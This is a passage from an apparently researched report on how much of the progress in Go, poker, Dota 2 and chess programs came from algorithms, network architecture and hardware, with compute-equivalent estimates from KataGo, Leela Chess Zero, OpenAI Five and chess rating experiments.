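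The 200 Elo is the top of the range, and the gain depends on the choice of openings. It also shrinks with longer searches, because both sides approach perfect play and draw more often. The network got worse on the full-size board, where it could no longer play some standard corner sequences correctly. So the gain comes partly from using the network's limited capacity for one board size instead of many, which is useful to someone who plays only 9×9 but isn't a general gain in efficiency.

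### Do comparable gains remain?

In the podcast interview that Go Magic published in edited form, Wu attributed KataGo's large savings to how much AlphaZero had left out. He said DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero plain to show that the basic method could beat earlier programs without game-specific improvements. Wu thinks its researchers knew that many improvements were possible and left them out to keep the research easy to analyse. Some developers concluded that it was best to add nothing, but when Wu and the developers of Leela Chess Zero tried adding to the method, an unusually large share of their ideas worked.

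If he is right, the factor of 50 measures progress from a starting point that its creators had not tried to make efficient. It is weak evidence of how fast an already optimised program can improve. KataGo's next documented gain, in 2020, was a factor of 1.5 to 2. Another factor of 50 would take six to ten improvements of that size.

There are also reasons to think useful gains remain. Wu said in the same interview that he often had enough computation for only one run, so he couldn't compare alternatives such as different network sizes. In 2019 he mostly guessed how much weight to give the additional predictions during training. The new optimizer helped produce a strong network from old games, and in September 2026 the developers expected further gains from fixing problems in training their new transformer networks. More improvements worth a factor of 1.5 or 2 therefore seem likely, but another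 factor of 50 from the same kind of easy fixes seems unlikely unless the current methods have a major inefficiency that nobody has noticed.

### Poker

The drop in training compute was even larger in poker. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus trained for eight days on a 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours. Brown has put the training of its predecessor, Libratus, at 3 million core hours, while Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives around 15 million. PSC, the Pittsburgh centre whose supercomputer Libratus used, gives 19 million. These figures may cover different parts of the project. Pluribus needed between 240 and 1,500 times less computation than Libratus, depending on the figure used.

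Some of the saving came from a better training algorithm. Both programs used forms of counterfactual regret minimization, in which the program plays hands against itself, works out how much better each alternative action would have done, and chooses the better actions more often. Play is random at first, so the program learns little from the earliest hands, but in the original algorithm they keep influencing the strategy. After 100 rounds of training, the first round still has 1/100 of the total weight. Early in its training, Pluribus gave later rounds more weight, which cuts that share to 1/5,050. It also skipped very bad actions in 95% of rounds.

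Carnegie Mellon University, however, calls the new search algorithm the main breakthrough. Pluribus played directly from its precomputed strategy, called a blueprint, mainly in the first of four betting rounds and searched for a better strategy after that, so the blueprint could be much coarser. More search during play would normally take more inference compute, but Pluribus ran on far fewer cores than Libratus, so it used less compute for both training and inference.

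Libratus and Pluribus played different games, so the ratio of their training computation is an unreliable measure of progress. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* provides a better comparison because all its programs play two-player poker. Modicum, which could run on a laptop and used an early form of Pluribus's search, trained for 700 core hours. Two other programs used far more: Slumbot, an earlier program, took about 250,000 core hours (about 360 times as much), and Baby Tartanian8 took about 2 million (about 2,900 times as much).

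Modicum beat both of them with search and lost to both without it. Its training took little computation because it did much of the work during play. Search took an average of 20 seconds per hand on four cores, or 80 core-seconds. At that rate, Modicum could play about 90 million hands before its search had used as much computation as Baby Tartanian8's training. The saving therefore holds for any realistic number of hands, but it came mostly from search, and better training alone would not have produced it.

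### Dota 2 and the cost of finding out

The savings described so far came from new algorithms, but OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 shows how much a developer can save with the same learning algorithm by knowing in advance what works. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, doesn't search, so its strength comes from its trained network and a few hand-written rules.

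*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over ten months. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. During those ten months, the developers changed the network, its inputs and the training settings, and the game's publisher released new versions. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the trained weights into the altered network. They called this surgery and did it more than 20 times.

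After the match, the team trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code, network design and game version. Training took about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original total. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, equivalent to a lead of more than 670 Elo points, and was still improving when the team stopped training it. It must have matched OpenAI Five earlier in training, so reaching equal strength took less than a fifth of the original computation.

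Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have run Rerun first, because its settings came from the original run. Early in the project, for instance, the machines playing the games sent in their data only after a game had finished. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and training on the old data was often useless or harmful. The developers switched to sending data about every half minute of play, and Rerun did this from the start. The two runs together used 920 petaflop/s-days, which is the better figure for the computation OpenAI needed to reach Rerun's strength for the first time.

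Knowledge explains only part of the difference. OpenAI Five spent part of its training on versions of the game that no longer mattered for the final match. It also levelled off below the strength Rerun reached, which suggests the repeated surgery did some lasting harm. Surgery was still worthwhile while the developers were experimenting. Twenty restarts, each using as much computation as Rerun, would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used, although the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart.

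Training faster to meet a deadline also takes more computation. In small experiments early in training, Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data per training step, with eight times the hardware, made training only about 2.5 times faster. The faster run therefore used about 3.2 times as much computation to reach the same strength. They suspect that the difference is smaller later in training. If large Go projects lose efficiency in a similar way, ELF could have reached the same strength with fewer than 74 GPU-years of computation by training for longer than two weeks.

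KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years also exclude the computation used to find out which techniques worked. Wu's earlier run in February 2019 used up to 35 GPUs for a week, or at most 0.7 GPU-years. He also tested his techniques in ten runs of about two days each. If each used around 20 GPUs, as the main run did in its first two days, they add about 1.1 GPU-years. Including all these runs brings KataGo's total to about 3.2 GPU-years and reduces its advantage over ELF from 53-fold to 23-fold. Wu had also tested global pooling and ownership prediction beforehand on records of human games, which required no self-play.

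ELF's figure of 74 GPU-years also excludes the team's prototype and its search for good settings. DeepMind had not published some of the constants in AlphaZero's search, so Tian and colleagues had to find them by experiment. One of these constants keeps parallel threads from all exploring the same line. With the best values they tried, the program played about evenly against their default, but with the lowest it won only 22% of games against the default, a loss of about 220 Elo. Anyone who read their paper could avoid that loss without extra computation.

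## Does network architecture matter when computation is held equal?

In Wu's tests, architecture contributed a factor of only 1.6 to KataGo's savings in training compute. DeepMind had measured a much larger effect two years earlier, when two changes to AlphaGo's network together added about 1,200 Elo at equal time. Later gains have been smaller, and the largest recent ones come from transformers. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer chess program built on AlphaZero's design, started using them in 2022, and KataGo adopted them in 2026.

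### AlphaGo Zero's four networks

AlphaGo Zero's network differed from AlphaGo Lee's in two ways. First, it was a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, rather than a plain convolutional network, in which each layer's output replaces its input. A residual block can easily pass its input through unchanged, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Second, AlphaGo Zero merged the policy and value networks into one.

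In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the separate effects of replacing plain networks with residual ones and merging the policy and value networks. They trained all four combinations on the same 2 million self-play games, put each into AlphaGo Zero's search and played them against each other at five seconds per move. Switching to residual networks added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

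The residual networks were also deeper, with 20 blocks of two layers each compared with 12 layers in the plain networks, so each evaluation took roughly three times as much computation. The program still gained 600 Elo. The test doesn't separate the effect of the residual connections from that of the extra depth, which is hard to do in practice because plain networks of 40 layers tend to train badly.

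Some of the second gain comes from speed, since one network needs about half the computation of two. By KataGo's rule of thumb, doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 Elo, which leaves 350 to 450 Elo unexplained. Silver and his co-authors credit most of the gain to the shared network, which has to find features useful for both predicting moves and evaluating positions. It predicted professional players' moves slightly less accurately than a separate policy network but evaluated positions more accurately.

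### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI could improve very suddenly. In October 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for his side. He recalled that Hanson had doubted architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and used a simpler design than its predecessors, yet it was stronger than they were.

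Hanson replied that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool. Computers have long had simple tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a regression line, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as a welcome addition. But he argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, in which architecture matters much less than a large amount of detail. He therefore didn't expect architecture to be the key to human-level AI.

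The four-network test supports Yudkowsky on the narrow question of architecture. All four networks learned from the same games, so neither human knowledge nor the amount of data can explain a gap of about 1,200 Elo. The test doesn't support the part of his argument about discarding human knowledge, because none of the networks learned from human games.

KataGo's later history looks closer to Hanson's view. The program reduced the computation it needed through several modest techniques, some of which reintroduced knowledge of Go. Neither result settles the larger dispute, because Hanson already accepted that architecture matters in simple tools, and a Go program is one.

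### Correcting for speed

KataGo's main architectural change before transformers was the nested bottleneck network, which joined its public training run in January 2023. Each block halves the number of channels, runs two ordinary residual blocks on the narrower signal, then widens it again. The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so halving the width cuts the computation to a quarter. The developers can use the computation this saves for more layers or a wider network.

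KataGo's release notes, *New Neural Net Architecture!*, describe a network with 18 blocks of a new design, which the project had trained for a tournament in 2022. The developers expected it to be about as strong as their 60-block networks. On some machines it ran faster than the 60-block networks but slower than the 40-block ones, and on others it was at least as fast as a 40-block network.

Suppose that "about as strong" means equal at equal visits. To find the lead at equal time, let r be the new network's speed divided by the old network's, in evaluations per second, and let d be the Elo gained from each doubling of computation per move. Then

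equal-time lead = equal-visits lead + d × log₂(r)

The 60-block networks are 320 channels wide and the 40-block ones 256. By Wu's measure of blocks times channels squared, an evaluation with the 60-block network takes 60 × 320² / (40 × 256²) = 2.3 times as much computation. A new network that runs at 40-block speed is therefore about 2.3 times as fast as the 60-block network it matches in strength. That is 1.2 doublings, so

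equal-time lead = 0 + 150 × 1.2 = 180 Elo

or 300 Elo if each doubling is worth 250. The new network would score 74% to 85% against the old one in equal time, although the two are level at equal visits.

The compute-equivalent gain that corresponds to this lead is

compute-equivalent gain = r × 2^(equal-visits lead / d)

If the new network has no lead at equal visits, the gain equals the speed ratio r, or 2.3. This figure is more reliable than most because it doesn't depend on the Elo value of a doubling, which is uncertain. On a machine where the new network is only 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 1.5.

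Not all of this is due to the nested blocks. KataGo's developers made other major improvements to training at the same time and say that the new networks learn more effectively. Speed also depends on hardware and implementation, as well as the amount of arithmetic. A poster in the Life in 19x19 thread *How many playouts did KataGo typically get during that amount of time* noted that these can make a difference of up to a factor of two between KataGo and ELF, "easily more than 100 Elo". A new architecture can therefore lose to an old one at first simply because programmers have had years to make the old one fast.

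### Fitting transformers to a chessboard

A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. Information about a piece on h8 has to pass through at least seven layers to reach a1, in the opposite corner, although a bishop can cross the board in one move. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), Leela's convolutional networks often missed ideas that involved distant squares.

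A transformer avoids this through attention, which lets every square use information from every other square within a single layer. For each square, the network computes a query vector q and a key vector k, each with n numbers. The score between squares i and j is

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √n + b(i, j)

The network converts the scores for square i into weights that add up to 1, then gives the square a weighted average of the information from all 64 squares. The bias b(i, j) encodes the relative position of the two squares. Attention does not account for position by itself, so without a bias or some other encoding, the network would have no information about which squares share a diagonal.

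The choice of encoding mattered a great deal. Language models often use encodings that weaken the link between distant words, and Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer applied one of these to the board written out as a line of text. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that this weakens the link between opposite corners the most, even though they share a main diagonal.

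Leela's developers first gave the network a trainable bias for each pair of squares. They estimate that the network then played as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed. Next they made the bias depend on the position, using a module called smolgen. Smolgen compresses the whole board into a short vector and uses it to generate a 64-by-64 table of biases for each attention head, which is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. When pawns block the centre, for example, the network can weaken links between distant squares. Smolgen made the network play as if it were another 50% larger, but slowed it by 10%.

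The developers list four generations of transformers. The ratings are for the raw network, relative to T78, their strongest convolutional network:

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Billion operations per position | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.45 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.64 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 3.96 | +123 |
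| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.16 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.61 | +270 |

BT4 is 270 Elo stronger than T78 in Lc0's own table, although Lc0 describes the difference as nearly 300. In the same table, the first transformer matched T78 with less than half the computation. Smolgen and more attention heads then added 110 Elo while computation fell by 30%. The last 91 Elo came mainly from a larger network, which used 83% more computation per position.

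Leela's developers tested dozens of other changes to the architecture, and many brought no noticeable benefit in chess. These included several that work well in language models, such as mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input. Widening the feed-forward layers, which process each square separately after attention, also helped very little.

### How much of the gain is architecture?

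T78 and BT4 date from different periods of the project and may have been trained differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture. Comparisons with AlphaZero have a similar weakness. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that a transformer with 6 million parameters was 485 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's raw network with an eighth of the computation per move. But the transformer was trained on 53 million games played by a much larger transformer that searched 600 positions per move. AlphaZero had no such teacher, so an unknown share of the 485 Elo comes from better training data. The one-eighth figure also excludes the computation used to generate those games.

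A controlled test by Monroe and colleagues avoids both problems. They trained four small transformers on the same data for 1.4 million steps each and changed only how the network encodes position and, in one case, its size. Their method, Geometric Attention Bias, works like smolgen:

| Position encoding | Parameters (millions) | Million operations per position | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector for each square | 3.67 | 210 | 0 ± 18 |
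| Bias based on the distance and direction between squares | 3.67 | 210 | 40 ± 18 |
| Geometric Attention Bias, smaller network | 2.51 | 131 | −4 ± 18 |
| Geometric Attention Bias | 4.01 | 228 | 83 ± 18 |

The smaller network with the new encoding was about as strong as the network with the simplest encoding, which used 1.6 times as much computation. This comparison measures the compute-equivalent gain directly, without requiring an estimate of how much Elo a doubling of computation adds. All four networks trained for the same number of steps, so training the smaller network also took less computation by about the same factor, excluding the computation used to generate the games.

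Monroe and Chalmers found a slightly larger effect with a different encoding. It raised the share of moves the network predicted correctly from 57.4% to 59.3%, a little more than the gain of about 1.5 percentage points from doubling the size of such a network. Both comparisons are between transformers, so they don't measure the advantage of transformers over convolutional networks.

### Why search shrinks the gain

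Raw-network ratings overstate what a better architecture adds to a complete program. Monroe and colleagues tested two networks with the same sizes and computation per position as T78 and BT4. Without search, the transformer had a rating of 2,374 and the convolutional network 2,096, a difference of 278 Elo. They then put both into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, with equal time on the same GPUs:

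| Playouts per game by the convolutional network | Transformer's lead in Elo | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 112 ± 7 | 47% |
| 320,000 | 111 ± 7 | 50% |
| 640,000 | 105 ± 7 | 52% |

Search reduced the lead by more than half, because it corrects many of the errors that separate the raw networks.

Suppose one network makes six serious mistakes per game without search and another makes three. If search eliminates nine in ten of them, the rates fall to 0.6 and 0.3. The better network still makes half as many mistakes, but about 40% of games between the two now contain no serious mistake by either side. Most of those games end in a draw, which reduces the Elo gap.

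When the networks looked one move ahead, evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best, the transformer led by 298 Elo, about the same as without any lookahead. The lead shrank only with a full search, and searching longer barely reduced it further. Four times as much thinking time cut it from 112 to 105 Elo, a change within the margin of error.

The time limits were very short, at roughly 8 to 32 seconds for a whole game plus a small increment per move. Engines in tournaments search far longer on faster machines, so the lead could be smaller in those conditions. A lead of about 110 Elo is still large for a mature chess engine. Monroe and colleagues compare it with the 46 Elo gain that Stockfish's developers measured from version 16 to version 17, after 14 months of work. Leela with transformers later won tournaments that Stockfish also played in.

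Part of the 110 Elo may come from speed. The transformer does 39% less arithmetic per position, so it could search up to 1.6 times as many positions in the same time if arithmetic were the only limit on speed. If each doubling of search added 50 to 70 Elo, as it did for Schultz and colleagues' chess model, this would account for 35 to 50 Elo. The rest would come from more accurate predictions on each visit.

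### Transformers reach Go

Early attempts to use transformers in AlphaZero-style programs were disappointing. In 2023, researchers tried vision transformers, which were designed for images, in a chess program and found them too slow for search. A faster mixture of convolution and attention helped, but changing the network's inputs and the way it learned to predict results helped more, improving the program by up to 180 Elo. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a Go program built on a vision transformer to test for weaknesses shared with convolutional programs. At 32,768 visits, it was still just short of superhuman.

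Attention also takes more computation on a Go board. A chess network compares 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares in each head, while a full-size Go network compares 361 × 361 = 130,321 pairs of points. Convolution fits Go better than chess, because stones don't move and much of the fighting is local. These differences may help explain why transformers reached the leading open-source chess program about four years before they reached KataGo.

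*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) introduced a compromise called ResTNet, which alternates residual blocks with transformer blocks. Its developers wanted to improve the recognition of patterns that cross the whole board. One example is the ladder, which KataGo's network receives as a ready-made input. They tested small networks of six blocks against four KataGo networks in Go and against the program MoHex in Hex:

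| Game | Win rate with residual blocks only | Best win rate with mixed blocks | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 54.6% | 60.8% | 44 |
| 19×19 Go | 53.6% | 60.9% | 52 |
| 19×19 Hex | 50.4% | 58.0% | 53 |

A small slowdown can cancel a gain of this size. If the mixed network leads by 52 Elo at equal visits and each doubling of visits adds 250 Elo, it loses the whole lead at equal time when each evaluation takes 16% longer. At 150 Elo per doubling, it loses the lead when each evaluation takes 27% longer.

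The small networks may also exaggerate the benefit of attention. Six residual blocks of two layers each can carry information a distance of only about 12 points, which isn't far enough to cross a full-size board. A 20-block network doesn't have this problem, and KataGo's global pooling already carries information across the board without attention.

Evidence from full-size networks is more relevant but less precise. KataGo added support for transformers in version 1.17.0, in July 2026, and brought them into its main training run in August. Its developers describe transformers as generally much stronger than the previous architecture for the same computation. Their training site doesn't give an Elo difference at equal time. Its main ratings compare networks at equal visits, so readers would also need the networks' speeds to estimate that difference.

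One outside report suggests that the correction for speed may be small. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer without changing the number of playouts. It reported much stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. If the speed is the same, r is close to 1 and almost all of the lead at equal visits carries over to equal time. But AI Sensei gives no rating and has a commercial interest in promoting the upgrade, so its report is only weak support for the developers' claim.

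These results improved on the early failures mainly because developers had adapted transformers better to board games. In chess, they gave each square its own place in the input and let the network learn which squares are related. Programmers also wrote faster code for attention. Monroe and colleagues add their bias to the attention scores partly because existing fast routines can handle it in that form. Developers also trained candidate networks on existing games, which greatly reduces the computation needed to find out which designs work.

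### What an architecture is worth in computation

With the Elo values for a doubling from earlier experiments, these gains can go on a common scale:

| Change | Evidence | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero: residual and deeper network | over 600 Elo at equal time | 5 to 16 |
| AlphaGo Zero: joint policy and value network | about 600 Elo at equal time | 5 to 16 |
| KataGo: nested bottleneck | similar strength, higher speed | up to about 2.3 |
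| Chess transformer: better position encoding | similar strength with less computation | 1.6 |
| Leela: transformer instead of convolutional network | about 110 Elo at equal time | 3 to 4.6 |

The figures for AlphaGo Zero are based on a gain of 150 to 250 Elo per doubling of computation, and the figure for Leela on 50 to 70. Leela's is the least certain because its rate comes from a different chess program. At the Go rate, 110 Elo would match only 1.4 to 1.7 times as much computation. The AlphaGo Zero figures are also rough, but even at 250 Elo per doubling, the two changes together match 28 times as much computation during play.

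These results indicate that architecture matters. Larger budgets are unlikely to explain them, because the comparisons hold time per move or computation per position equal or nearly equal. The evidence is strongest for AlphaGo Zero. The newer gains correspond to one or two doublings of computation, much less than the fiftyfold difference in training compute between ELF and KataGo. A developer could make up for an older architecture of this kind with far more hardware than its rivals, but not with the same hardware.

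Architecture can also save more computing time than the table suggests. Self-play uses the network too, so a network that reaches the same strength in half the time roughly halves the computing time needed to generate training games. The project can then play twice as many games or search each move more deeply, and some of the strength that later appears to come from extra training would really come from the architecture.

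## How much of chess engines' progress came from hardware, and how much from software?

Testers can separate the effects of better programs and faster hardware more directly in chess than in Go, because they can run old chess engines on new computers and slow new engines down to the speed of old machines. In most of the evidence since the mid-1990s, software accounts for between 55% and 77% of the Elo gained. The main exception is a 2010 test of the engine Crafty, whose author attributed two thirds of the gain to hardware.

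The disagreement predates all of these tests. In 1990 Hans Berliner's team, which built the chess machine HiTech, argued that deeper search would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future without more chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, whose machine later became Deep Blue, forecast a rating of 3,400 from searching 14 or 15 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side). According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

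### Two engines on two computers

The cleanest test takes an old engine and a new one, runs both on an old computer and a new one, and compares the four ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has done this for a few engines as part of its regular rating work. These ratings come from the list that Sandin and Haworth (2020) published as *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*:

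| | Athlon (one core, 1.2 GHz) | Q6600 (four cores, 2.4 GHz) | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 8 (2004) | 2,800 | 2,889 | 89 |
| Deep Rybka 3 (2008) | 3,072 | 3,194 | 122 |
| Gain from software | 272 | 305 | |

Rybka on the newer Q6600 computer was rated 394 points higher than Shredder on the older Athlon. If the software changes first, Rybka adds 272 points and the Q6600 then adds 122, so software accounts for 69% of the gain. If the hardware changes first, the Q6600 adds 89 points and Rybka then adds 305, so software accounts for 77%.

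Both calculations are correct. They differ because Rybka gained 33 points more from the faster computer than Shredder did, and each calculation counts those 33 points toward whichever factor changes second. The 33 points could be noise, since the four ratings have a combined margin of error of about 50. With Deep Fritz 8 as the old engine, rated 2,781 on the slower computer and 2,900 on the faster one, software's share is 70% or 71%, depending on which factor changes first.

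Over longer periods the order could matter more, because programmers write software for the computers they have. Paul Christiano proposed a test of this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered $1,000 for any plausible version of the test and up to $10,000 for a convincing one.

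His design has two matches. In the first, the old engine plays on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to keep up. Suppose the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old computer's power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second. The new software is then 100 times as efficient at the job the old engine was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 in the second match is adaptation.

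Christiano wanted to forecast how fast software improves when developers invest heavily in it, and the first factor matters most for that forecast. He asked testers to give both engines the old machine's memory in the first match and preferably to remove opening books and endgame tables, which store moves or results computed in advance. He also wanted them to check the results against a third engine, in case one of the two played unusually well against the other.

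### A modern engine at 1990s speed

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke had already done something close to the first match. Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine that does not use a neural network, in 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and several older engines, limiting the number of positions each side could search. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994, Stockfish's rating fell to 2,850, about the same as Garry Kasparov's. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

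The 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives the measurements in more detail. hippke started from a published rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly matched Stockfish 8 against itself with half the time. Every second step is shown here:

| Positions per move | Elo | Lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
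| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

Cutting the search to a quarter lowers the rating by 34 Elo points at the top of the table and 536 at the bottom, so the value of faster hardware depends heavily on how fast the computer already was. The measurements for individual steps are noisy. The first ones rest on about 100 games each, which is too few to measure a difference of 14 or 20 points, and the later ones rest on up to 1,000. Matches between copies of one engine also tend to exaggerate Elo differences, and any exaggeration adds up down the table.

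A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has yet found algorithms good enough to do it on them. By hippke's 2021 estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 computer, while actual PC engines reached it around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years. The 2020 post gives the same gap as two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The two figures agree if computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months, because ten years of doubling brings a factor of about 1,000 at the faster rate and 100 at the slower one.

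The 1997 date is less certain than the gap in strength. A Pentium 75 from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds per move, the time used for the starting rating of 3,302, it would search about 140,000 positions per move, which corresponds to nearly 3,000 Elo in the measurements. On that assumption, Stockfish would have passed Kasparov before 1997. hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. The tests also gave the slowed engine more memory than a typical old computer had, which inflates the estimated overhang, but nobody had optimised Stockfish for such a machine, which lowers the estimate.

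The estimate also covers only past progress. Software from 2016 could do things on a 1990s computer that 1990s software could not, but this doesn't show how much better future engines could play on today's computers. hippke guessed, without a measurement to support it, that future algorithms would make roughly 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware.

### An old engine on a modern computer

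The other half of the test was to run an old engine on modern hardware. The 1997 version of Fritz, a leading commercial engine, couldn't communicate with modern testing software, so hippke used Rebel 6, a strong engine from the mid-1990s. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a rented server in 2021, with each engine using one core. It drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it 941 Elo behind, with a margin of error of 63.

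Stockfish's published rating at that speed was 3,630, so Rebel's rating on the modern machine works out to 2,689. The SSDF had rated Rebel 2,415 on a Pentium 90. About 200 times as much computation added 274 points, or 36 per doubling. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points, of which hardware accounts for 23% and software for 77%.

This calculation changes the hardware first; changing the software first gives software a smaller share. Nobody ran Stockfish 13 on a Pentium 90, but if it lost as much from such a slowdown as Stockfish 8 did, roughly 430 points, its rating there would be about 3,200. Software would then account for 785 of the 1,215 points, or 65%. The result also depends on which Swedish list is used for the starting rating. Rebel 6 on a Pentium 90 is rated 2,415 on the 1996 list but 2,308 on the July 2020 list. Using the later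 rating in the hardware-first calculation raises the hardware gain to 381 points and lowers software's share from 77% to 71%.

A smaller experiment by hippke, which compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021), came closer to Christiano's design. hippke first fixed the new version's computation and found that the old one needed about 32 times as much to match it. When the old version's computation was fixed at 10 million positions per move, the new one needed 375,000 to match it, a factor of 27. Because the two factors are so close, adaptation to bigger computers seems to have contributed little to Stockfish's progress over these eight years. However, the second factor comes from only ten games, and all the games were fast.

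In the same comparison, hippke credited hardware with 30% to 50% of the progress. That seems too high. A typical good processor became eight times as fast in those years, which raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The rating list CCRL, which compares engines on equivalent hardware, puts the two versions 379 points apart. Dividing 189 by 379 gives the 50%, but the 379 points include no hardware gain. Total progress was 189 + 379 = 568 points, so hardware contributed a third and software two thirds.

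Regan mentions a 2014 match with an even larger hardware gap. The engine Komodo 8, running on a smartphone, played Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few to measure the rating difference, but the result makes it unlikely that hardware produced most of the progress of those eight years.

### Why Crafty gave the opposite answer

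Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, reached the opposite conclusion in 2010. In *Final results*, posted under the name bob, he compared Crafty 10.18, from 1995, with the then-current version, 23.4. Each played 30,000 games per run against the same opponents on the same hardware, and the newer version was 360 points stronger.

To estimate the hardware gain, Hyatt reran the 1995 version of Crafty with half the usual time and then a quarter, leaving its opponents at full speed. Its rating fell by 76 points after the first cut and by about another 88 after the second, which he rounded to 80 points per doubling. Crafty searched 20,000 positions a second on a Pentium 90 and 30 million on a six-core machine of 2010. He counted this as a speedup of about 1,000 after allowing for the inefficiency of parallel search, which is about ten doublings, or 800 points. Hardware therefore accounts for 800 of the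 1,160 points, or 69%.

The 360 points are a solid measurement, but they apply only to Crafty. Another forum member, rbarreira, objected that the question was how far chess software as a whole had advanced. Crafty was competitive with the best programs in the mid-1990s, but by Hyatt's own estimate it was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka in 2010. Adding that gap raises the software gain to 560 to 660 points and software's share to 41% to 45%.

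The 800-point estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from two measured halvings to ten. Rebel gained only 36 points per doubling in hippke's later test. At that rate, ten doublings would add 360 points, exactly as much as Crafty's software did. But Stockfish 8 lost more points with each successive cut in speed, which suggests that Hyatt's figure could be too low for the slowest machines.

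A second experiment helps explain why newer engines gain more from fast computers. In *hardware doubling number for Crafty*, Hyatt halved the thinking time of version 23.4 and found that it lost almost 100 points, compared with 76 for the 1995 version. He suspected the cause was the branching factor, which is how many times larger the search gets with each extra ply. It was about 5 for the old version, in the few positions he tried, and about 2 for the new one. Doubling the speed adds a full ply to the search when the branching factor is 2, but only log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 of a ply when it is 5.

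Regan credits two techniques with much of the software gain. With late move reductions, the engine searches the few most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. With null-move pruning, it lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if the engine's own position still looks good enough, the line probably needs no further search. Alpha-beta search alone reduces the branching factor to about 6 at best, and techniques like these can bring it below 2.

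If the difference between 76 and 100 points per doubling held over all ten doublings, the newer Crafty would gain 1,000 points from hardware instead of 800. On a 1995 computer, it would then lead the old version by only 160 points. Software's share would be 31% if the hardware were changed first and 14% if the software were changed first. This is a large extrapolation, but it shows how an order effect that is negligible over four years could become large over fifteen.

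Some of the programmers doubted that the effects of hardware and software can be separated. In a 2008 discussion, one argued that null moves and late move reductions help only when the computer is fast enough to search fairly deeply. Uri Blass replied that they would have worked at tournament speed on old machines too. When michiguel addressed which deserved the credit in *Hardware vs Software*, he wrote, "Neither! That is a synergistic effect." The slowed-down Stockfish's results support Blass, since it beat 1990s engines by a wide margin on comparable hardware.

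### The Swedish rating list

The SSDF's list covers a much longer period than any single experiment. Its top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984, for a machine with a 4 MHz processor, to 3,558 for Stockfish 11 in July 2020. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found that the top rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress.

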